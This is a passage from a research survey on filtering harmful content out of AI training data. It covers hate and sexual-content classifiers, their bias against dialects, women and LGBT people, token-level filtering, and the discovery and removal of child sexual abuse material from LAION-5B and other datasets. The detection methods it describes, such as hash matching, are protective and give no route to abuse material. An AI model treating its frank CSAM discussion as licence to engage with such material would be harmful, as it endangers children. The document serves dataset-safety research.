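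Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives are news reports. A report on a racist speech may quote the entire offending passage, and a few words of framing, such as "the senator told the crowd" or "critics condemned", make it Topical. TTP often mislabelled such pages, so HarmFormer learned from very similar news reports that had different labels.

Pornography rarely causes this problem because few news reports quote it at length. That probably explains much of the gap between the two categories in the table.

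The errors would matter more in a real dataset, where pages that report on hatred far outnumber those that promote it. At TTP's rates, a million FineWeb pages would include about 35,000 Topical pages on hate and violence and 3,000 Toxic ones. With a recall of 44%, HarmFormer would catch 1,320 of the Toxic pages. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the Topical pages, or 1,750, most of the pages it removed would be journalism, history and similar material.

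### Prompted models

Mendu and colleagues tested how much a prompted model improves when given better definitions. They ran Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's 1,680 test sentences, of which 522 were toxic.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3, its own categories | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3, with OpenAI's definitions | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3, with definitions and examples | 0.64 | 0.78 |
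| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| TTP | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Giving Llama Guard OpenAI's definitions and two examples per category raised its precision from 0.56 to 0.64 but slightly lowered its recall. TTP did best overall. HarmFormer had the next-best F1 score and is small enough to use on a large dataset.

### Cheap filters first

A cascade reduces computation by running a simple filter on every document and a more computationally demanding one only on the documents the first filter flags. O'Brien and colleagues built one to filter text about dangerous biology in their experiment. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the pretraining data for those terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two matches stayed in the dataset without further checks.

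The rest could go to a second stage, a ModernBERT classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It had to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, which shares much of its vocabulary. In the final phase of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so nearly half of the flagged documents stayed in.

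The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Without the word list, the classifier would have had to process about 12 times as many documents, using roughly 10% as much computation as training. That estimate is probably too high, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms and also take more computation to classify.

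The drawback is that the second stage can't recover anything the first one misses:

recall of the cascade = recall of the first filter × recall of the second on what the first flags.

If the word list catches 90% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 72%. Cascades therefore suit categories with distinctive terms, such as dangerous biology and pornography. Politely worded racism and encouragement to starve mostly lack such terms, so a word list would either miss them or flag so many pages that the cascade would save little computation.

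### Image classifiers and Stable Diffusion

Most NSFW filters for web images use a small classifier that converts CLIP's numerical representation of an image into a probability that the image is sexually explicit. Developers have often already run CLIP to match images with captions, so filtering takes little extra computation. *DataComp* (2023), which presents a large collection of captioned web images, reports that a modified version of LAION's classifier labelled 97.4% of test images correctly, compared with 96.1% for the original.

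DataComp also filtered the captions, as Birhane and colleagues later recommended for LAION. It used Detoxify, which scores text for seven kinds of toxicity, and discarded an image-caption pair if any score was above 0.1. Some sexual captions still got through, but a lower threshold would have produced many more false positives.

Stability AI faced a similar choice when filtering training images for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It used LAION's NSFW score with a threshold of 0.1, according to the Microsoft Azure model description *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*. LAION recommended 0.5. The lower threshold removed any image that the classifier rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe.

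The filter removed far more than pornography. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The new model was better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. LAION's classifier counted suggestive pictures as NSFW, so many ordinary photographs of people probably scored just above the 0.1 cutoff.

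Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it made by training the 2.0 model further on data filtered at a threshold of 0.98. This threshold removes only images that the classifier is almost certain are explicit. The company reported better anatomy and hands, and said that the filter still removed adult content. It didn't publish figures on how much explicit material the looser setting let through.

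### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

Text filters also require choosing a threshold. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, reports a toxicity threshold of 0.1 for web pages and court decisions, but no toxicity filter for scientific papers from one archive.

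A fixed threshold should remove more text from sources with more harmful content, but it does so reliably only if scores are comparable across sources. Often they aren't, especially when the sources are in different languages. Perspective scored an insult far lower in Hindi than in English, so most thresholds would remove only the English version.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, filtered toxic text. They trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. Because the filter removes a fixed share, scores only have to rank documents correctly within one language, and the developers know in advance how much data will be removed.

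The weakness is that 5% is unlikely to match the amount of toxic text. If 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, even a perfect classifier will remove 3% that are harmless. If 8% are toxic, at least 3% will stay in. In general, when the true share is *p*%,

highest possible precision = *p* ÷ 5 (up to 1), and highest possible recall = 5 ÷ *p* (up to 1).

The classifiers' training data also affects what they catch. For most languages, the examples came from PleIAs, whose scheme has no category for sexual content. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0 in any category, so even an implied stereotype was enough. For Chinese, they added a set of sexist comments. Pornography may therefore get a low toxicity score, although Apertus also has quality filters that could remove it.

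Much of the data didn't go through the toxicity filter. The team exempted code, mathematics and two educational web datasets because it judged that their makers had already been selective. One of the two, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first stage of training. Most of the model's 1,811 languages had no toxicity filter either.

### Removing words instead of pages

Most of these filters can only keep or remove a whole page. Token-level filtering works on the individual words or parts of words that a model learns from, so it could in principle block a racist speech quoted in a news report and keep the rest of the report.

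Rathi and Radford tested two versions of token filtering on medical text. In the first, called loss masking, the model still has the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model never receives them. The second made some sentences hard to follow but removed medical knowledge more thoroughly.

To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When they filtered by replacing tokens, an unfiltered model could match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, using less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

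The filter needs a label for every token, which would be impractical for people to provide. Rathi and Radford instead used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, 600 of which concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to related neighbouring tokens, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

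Running that tool on a full dataset would take too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web text was 0.894. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well, which is useful for harms that have no ready-made features.

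Token filtering also left the model easier to control than document filtering did. The team trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with replaced tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

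These results may not hold for hate or self-harm. Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models could recognise medical questions because the vocabulary was unfamiliar. A model trained without toxic passages will still learn most of the same words from harmless text. Labelling would also be harder, since "catheter" is a medical word in almost any sentence, while a post that praises hunger may contain no word that is harmful by itself.

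## What do filters remove by mistake, and whom does that affect?

Harm filters remove some medical, legal and everyday writing along with harmful text. Studies have found higher removal rates for text that mentions women, gay people or transgender people, and for text in African American English. A higher rate doesn't prove that a filter made more mistakes, because some groups are mentioned more often in pornographic or abusive text. Few studies have had people check what the filters removed.

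### C4's word blocklist

Much of the early evidence concerns C4's blocklist of "dirty" words. According to Dodge and colleagues, the list's original purpose was to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. They sorted 100,000 of the documents the list removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

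Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect, using a program trained on tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

The filter was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these removals therefore fitted the filter's purpose, but the mistaken ones included pages about same-sex marriage.

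The dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program and asked three native speakers of African American English to read about 1,000 of the texts it picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the program identified with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those it identified with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the texts counted in the 42% loss were probably junk.

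Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, though the three readers who judged the texts rarely agreed on which ones. They also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep English associated with White Americans than African American English.

### Which named people disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed filtering strategies and measured how often seven filters remove mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples from an August 2024 web crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained 128,000 mentions on average. The study's "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African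 Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist (mostly sexual words) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia style | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
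| Quality filter, OpenWebText style | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. The paper concludes that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove mentions of women more often, but the difference is negligible for one such classifier, Perspective API.

The quality filters affect the make-up of the dataset more than C4's blocklist does, because they removed far more text and a higher proportion of the mentions of men than of women. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the rates in the table, C4's blocklist would lower that share to 21.2%, and the OpenWebText-style filter would raise it to 24.7%.

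Nobody checked whether the removed sentences were harmless, so these removal rates are not false-positive rates. Some of the gap between men and women comes from actual sexual content. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common occupations in the original text. For men, the most removed occupations were almost the same as the most common ones. But one of the blocklist's five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name, so the filter may have removed some sentences about men only because of the name.

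The benchmark probably understates what C4 lost, because it applied the blocklist to single sentences, whereas C4's makers removed any document containing a blocked word. It also covers only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, most of whom are Western men.

### Comparing filters with guardrails

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, or chatbot safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a similar model from a safety benchmark. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60). But Qwen3Guard agreed more with C4's blocklist, a list of rude words (0.50), than with Llama Guard 3 (0.30).

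The audit then compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
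| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

According to the paper, all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Its figures support this for C4's blocklist and the three guardrails, but the other filters flag these groups at about the same rate as others or, in the case of transgender people, slightly less often.

The percentages are high because the audit calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 8 of them for sexual words, and 100 of 1,000 about another group, 50 of them for sexual words. The sexual-word list's rates for the two groups would be 80% and 50% among flagged sentences, but 0.8% and 5% among all sentences. The published rates also don't quite fit the description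 of the sample. If each sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%.

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart.

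The 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong on the web, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, leaving clear cases underrepresented. The students were also lenient in general. Their chance agreement of about 72% implies that each kept roughly 83% of all the sentences, if they were equally strict, so they kept flagged sentences about as often as any others. The paper acknowledges that two students can't represent the range of opinion. They also sometimes kept material that many developers would want to remove, such as an advertisement for call girls.

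### Women in image datasets

OpenAI found a similar problem in 2022 when it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. The company also trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced mostly men, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

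OpenAI suggested two causes: the dataset may have contained more sexualised pictures of women, and the classifiers may have been biased. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three other widely used classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on younger people and people with lighter skin. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three classifiers wrongly flagged artistic nudes of women significantly more often than those of men.

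Filters that don't target harmful content can also change who appears in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of DataComp's CLIP filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs that match best. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people were less likely to pass than pairs whose captions mentioned other identities. English captions passed 48% of the time, probably because CLIP learned from English captions.

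Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already less common lost a larger share of its pictures. Among young people, however, pictures of women were more likely to pass the filter than pictures of men. The reverse was true for older people.

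These groups are software estimates, and some websites may have better captions than others. But the CLIP filter discarded 70% of the pairs, compared with about 5% for OpenAI's harm filters, so it could have a much larger effect on who appears in the dataset. It also did little to make up for the pornography that the NSFW filter missed, since many explicit images remained after both filters.

### The categories most at risk

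Filters for sexual content probably remove more harmless material in total than any other kind of filter, because developers use them widely and set them to catch a broad range of content. They remove sex education, medical pages, art and ordinary pictures of women. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, C4's mostly sexual blocklist removed several times as many mentions as the list of hate terms.

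Text removed as hate is the most likely to have been removed by mistake. About four in ten of HarmFormer's flags for hate and violence were wrong, often because it flagged news reports, compared with fewer than one in ten for sexual content. Reclaimed slurs are another common cause of mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a test in which four classifiers recognised only about 18 to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless. They classified non-hateful swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data had more examples of it.

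Some of these errors start with the people who label the training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a popular set of labelled tweets. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. The annotators had also labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often. Perspective API had the same weakness, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% but 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English.

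Self-harm filters may similarly remove health advice by mistake, since about four in ten of TTP's self-harm flags were wrong in its small expert test.

### Are the losses worth accepting?

OpenAI set its DALL·E 2 filters to catch nearly all sexual and violent images, even though most of the images the filters removed didn't violate its policy. It argued that developers can always teach a model something later, but find it much harder to make a model forget. This is a good argument when the lost material is plentiful or easy to replace. For example, a model that loses 4% of its sentences about famous Western women still has many others to learn from.

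The argument is weaker when there is little material to begin with. Deas and colleagues calculate that C4's blocklist reduced the share of documents in African American English from 0.11% of the dataset to 0.07%. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on such data will work badly for the people whose writing is missing, though they didn't train models to test this. Developers can also add the material back later only if they notice that it's missing. Removing too much may not make a model safer, either. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiment, the model trained only on the most innocuous pages complied with slightly more harmful requests than the one trained on unfiltered data.

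OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, although the document gives no figures.

Sabadin and colleagues point out that raising a filter's threshold also makes it miss more abuse aimed at the groups it used to over-flag. They tested five openly available systems in 11 languages on harmful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. They argue that systems should detect what a message does, such as threatening someone, instead of which words it contains. They have not yet tested whether such a system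 would do better. Two of them work for a safety-technology company.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

OpenAI's remedy for DALL·E 2 was to give more weight to pictures like those the filter had removed. If a filter removes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures from an equal mix, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every subject, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used

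weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered.

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset therefore gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions were both within about 1% of their original levels. The method can correct the proportions of the pictures that remain, but if a filter removes every picture of breastfeeding, for example, reweighting can't bring them back.

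When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the share who said it could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. The team did not train a new classifier on the changed labels.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to detect toxic text while a second program learns to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal data. The classifier is also trained to make that prediction harder, so that it relies less on dialect as a sign of toxicity. The method substantially reduced false positives on African American English and had little effect on overall performance. It corrects only for the dialect that the developers choose, so a filter for the whole web would need suitable examples from many other groups.

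## Why is child sexual abuse material handled separately?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would rank last by prevalence in almost any list of harmful content, but developers can't treat it as the least important category. The best-known search for it, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), covered the image dataset LAION-5B and led to 1,008 confirmed cases, or about one in every 5.8 million image-text pairs. A random sample of a million pairs would be large enough to measure most other categories, but would have about an 84% chance of containing no confirmed CSAM.

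Each photograph in child sexual abuse material (CSAM) records a crime against a particular child. Possessing CSAM is illegal in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the children are harmed again every time someone sees it. A dataset that contains CSAM harms the victims even if nobody trains a model on it, whereas a racist essay in a dataset does harm mainly through what a model learns from it.

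Researchers also can't audit this category in the usual way, by reading captions or viewing a sample of images. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explained that people who study datasets may not legally search for CSAM and must report any they come across. The evidence about LAION-5B was therefore anecdotal before the Stanford study. Thiel added that the relevant laws mostly concern deliberate possession, and that nobody was sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion.

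US law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that involves a person under 18. According to Creţu and colleagues, laws around the world already ban photographic AI-generated images that reproduce the likeness of a real child, but differ on drawings and other fictional depictions. These laws also restrict tests of finished models, because a researcher who checked whether an image generator could produce CSAM might create some. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless substitute in their experiments for legal and ethical reasons.

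### Matching known files

The main way to find CSAM without looking at it is to compare hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file to identify it. A few organisations have permission to view reported images, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). They add the hashes of confirmed images to lists, and a developer can check a dataset against those lists automatically.

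A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies only exact copies. If someone resizes an image or changes one pixel, its MD5 hash no longer matches. Perceptual hashing tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar hashes to images that look alike, so they can also recognise altered copies. The user must choose how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match, and a looser threshold produces more false matches.

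Neither kind of hash can identify an image that no authorised organisation has seen. To find new material, developers need a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. Someone trained and authorised to review the flagged images then has to decide which to report. In the United States, reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which works with the police.

### The search of LAION-5B

Thiel's project at the Stanford Internet Observatory began in about September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious material in LAION-5B and said that nobody would act on it. PhotoDNA found no matches in the sample that this person had provided, but the team decided to search more systematically. Thiel described the process to Hendrix:

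1. The team chose the images that seemed most likely to be illegal, largely by LAION's own safety scores, and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched and checked the files, so the researchers never downloaded them.
2. C3P staff examined the matches. They ruled out false positives and noted cases in which they couldn't judge the person's age.
3. The team searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones and sent hundreds of thousands of these to PhotoDNA.
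4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, scored images that PhotoDNA had not recognised. C3P reviewed those with the highest scores.
5. NCMEC supplied exact hashes, which the team compared with the hashes in LAION's metadata.

The search was slow, partly because PhotoDNA accepted only five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion images would have taken about 37 years.

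404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside experts confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the study covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. Scaling the confirmed cases up to the whole dataset would give about 184,000, a serious overestimate because the team had searched the most suspicious part.

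The study called 1,008 "a significant undercount". About 30% of the links that the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected links to CSAM to disappear faster than most. Thiel guessed that the true figure could be two to five times what the team had found. Developers who downloaded the images when more of the links worked may have trained models on some that the team could no longer check.

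Before releasing the dataset, LAION tried to remove illegal images by using CLIP to find those that matched a list of forbidden words. Thiel thought some of the words were badly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model hasn't really learned. Thiel argued that if LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known illegal image while building the dataset.

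LAION's NSFW classifier had given most of the confirmed images high scores for sexual content, but the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad selection that included images with high scores. Stability AI told The Register that it had used a filtered part of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that part contained CSAM.

Some of the images were on mainstream social media sites. Large platforms often check new uploads against hash lists, but Thiel suspected that many had never rechecked pictures posted before they began scanning, or before the relevant hashes were added to the lists. A web crawl can pick up those older pictures.

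### The withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. In its account of the cleanup, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

The dataset is a list of links, so if LAION had deleted only the illegal entries, anyone could have identified them by comparing the old and new versions. As Thiel pointed out, a public record of those changes would be a directory of CSAM. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that comparing the versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

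LAION searched for the illegal links by comparing three sets of hashes with hashes of its own images, which it had calculated in early 2023 for a study of dataset security. It didn't have to open any of the links.

| Source of the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | About 16.2 million | 2,236 |

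The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. One version also leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious words in the text. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, which removes most sexual images of any kind.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to CSAM that its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. It goes too far in saying that this result refutes claims of many thousands of such links, because the hashes could only identify exact copies of files that had already been listed. They would have missed resized copies of known images and any images the partners didn't know about.

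LAION also estimates that about 1,228 of the matched links were dead, by subtracting Thiel's 1,008 confirmed cases from the total. But some of those 1,228 could be live links from the more than 2,000 other suspected cases that Thiel found and outside experts had not confirmed.

The release couldn't change copies of LAION-5B that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on the data. LAION urged owners of the old copies to compare them with the new version and delete anything it had removed. Thiel estimated in 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and considered the models a greater source of harm than the dataset.

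### Amazon's reports

Amazon made by far the largest reported find in training data. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) says the company reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025 and removed them before training its models. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services that year, out of 1.5 million with any connection to generative AI. In 2024, all companies together made 67,000 AI-related reports, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

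Amazon probably did find some illegal images, but the number could be far below the million reported. The company told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" when matching hashes, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". It hasn't said how high that percentage was or how many files it scanned, so nobody outside the company can calculate how common CSAM was in its data.

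Many people also misunderstood what the reports were about. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Companies tick it in several situations, including when a user generates an illegal image and when a scan finds an old photograph in training data. None of the 380,000 reports with the box ticked that Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material, according to the company, but journalists and politicians took them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse.

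NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because they didn't include the file, its hash or the location where Amazon had found it. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

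A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset, because a developer loses very little by deleting a few hundred thousand harmless pictures from a collection of billions. It works badly for reporting, where each false match can waste an investigator's time and make real cases harder to find. Developers could delete everything above a loose threshold and use a stricter one, with human checks, to decide what to report. OpenAI describes a similar policy of removing the CSAM it detects in training data and reporting the cases it has confirmed.

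In 2025, NCMEC also received more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data from sources other than Amazon. This suggests that the problem didn't end with LAION-5B, although NCMEC doesn't say how many different images or datasets were involved.

### Classifiers for new images

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how well classifiers could recognise new CSAM. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier with a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performed in tests. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the release. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases, under controlled access.

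According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its previous tool while finding about as many abusive images. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be CSAM. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM. Another tester, SafetyKit, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. The classifier also has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

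The classifier works much less well for some children than for others. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the disclosure and expect OpenAI to investigate the cause. They suspect that other companies' classifiers have similar gaps, but those companies don't publish comparable figures. The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

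ROOST warns that a classifier's precision in a test can be very different from its precision on real uploads. The difference would probably be greater in a web dataset, because CSAM is so rare there. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of CSAM and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. If LAION-5B contained 2,236 illegal images, the classifier would find about 1,900 of them, along with 585,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.3% of its flags would be correct. A developer could delete all the flagged images, but no child-safety organisation could easily review that many.

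Hash matching avoids most of this problem for known images, so LAION now recommends it to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. Classifiers are still the only automatic way to find images that haven't already been identified.

### Why removing CSAM may not be enough

Image generators can combine subjects they learned separately, so a model trained on adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM without having trained on any. Thiel writes that the CSAM in LAION-5B probably had some influence on models trained on it, but that the amount doesn't necessarily mean it added much to this ability. Thiel was more concerned about images that appeared repeatedly in the dataset, which could reinforce pictures of specific victims.

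Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations. Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the main study of this approach, complains that many companies don't disclose which measures they use or how well those measures work (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

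Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in images and captions. The best found 94% of the children, but the most accurate methods needed a lot of computing power. In a dataset with 50 million pictures of children, that rate would leave 3 million in the data. They then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered data and found that filtering gave only limited protection. Because the experiments used a harmless substitute for CSAM, they can't show exactly how well filtering would protect against real CSAM.

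Filtering also made the generators worse at depicting innocent subjects that often appear with children, such as playgrounds. When asked for a picture of a mother, the unfiltered models often showed a woman with a baby. The filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but also made the women look noticeably older.

Developers could remove adult sexual content instead of images of children, which would prevent the same combination and keep ordinary family photographs in the dataset. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children because "under 18" is a clearer definition than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to turn into a reliable filter. An earlier team removed all images of people. This prevents the harm, but the team's model could no longer generate people, a limitation few developers would want in a general-purpose image generator.

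## How should filtering effort be divided among the categories?

Developers should spend the next hour or dollar where it prevents the most harm, which may not be the category with the most toxic pages. To compare categories, a developer needs to estimate five things for each one: how common it is, how much removing it changes the model's behaviour, how severe the harm is, how well a classifier detects it, and how much the pages removed by mistake are worth. A simple way to combine them is

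net benefit = (toxic pages removed × effect × severity) − (harmless pages removed × value).

"Effect" is the amount of harmful output that removing one toxic page prevents, "severity" is how bad that output is, and "value" is what the model loses when one harmless page is removed. Prevalence and the classifier's accuracy determine how many toxic and harmless pages are removed.

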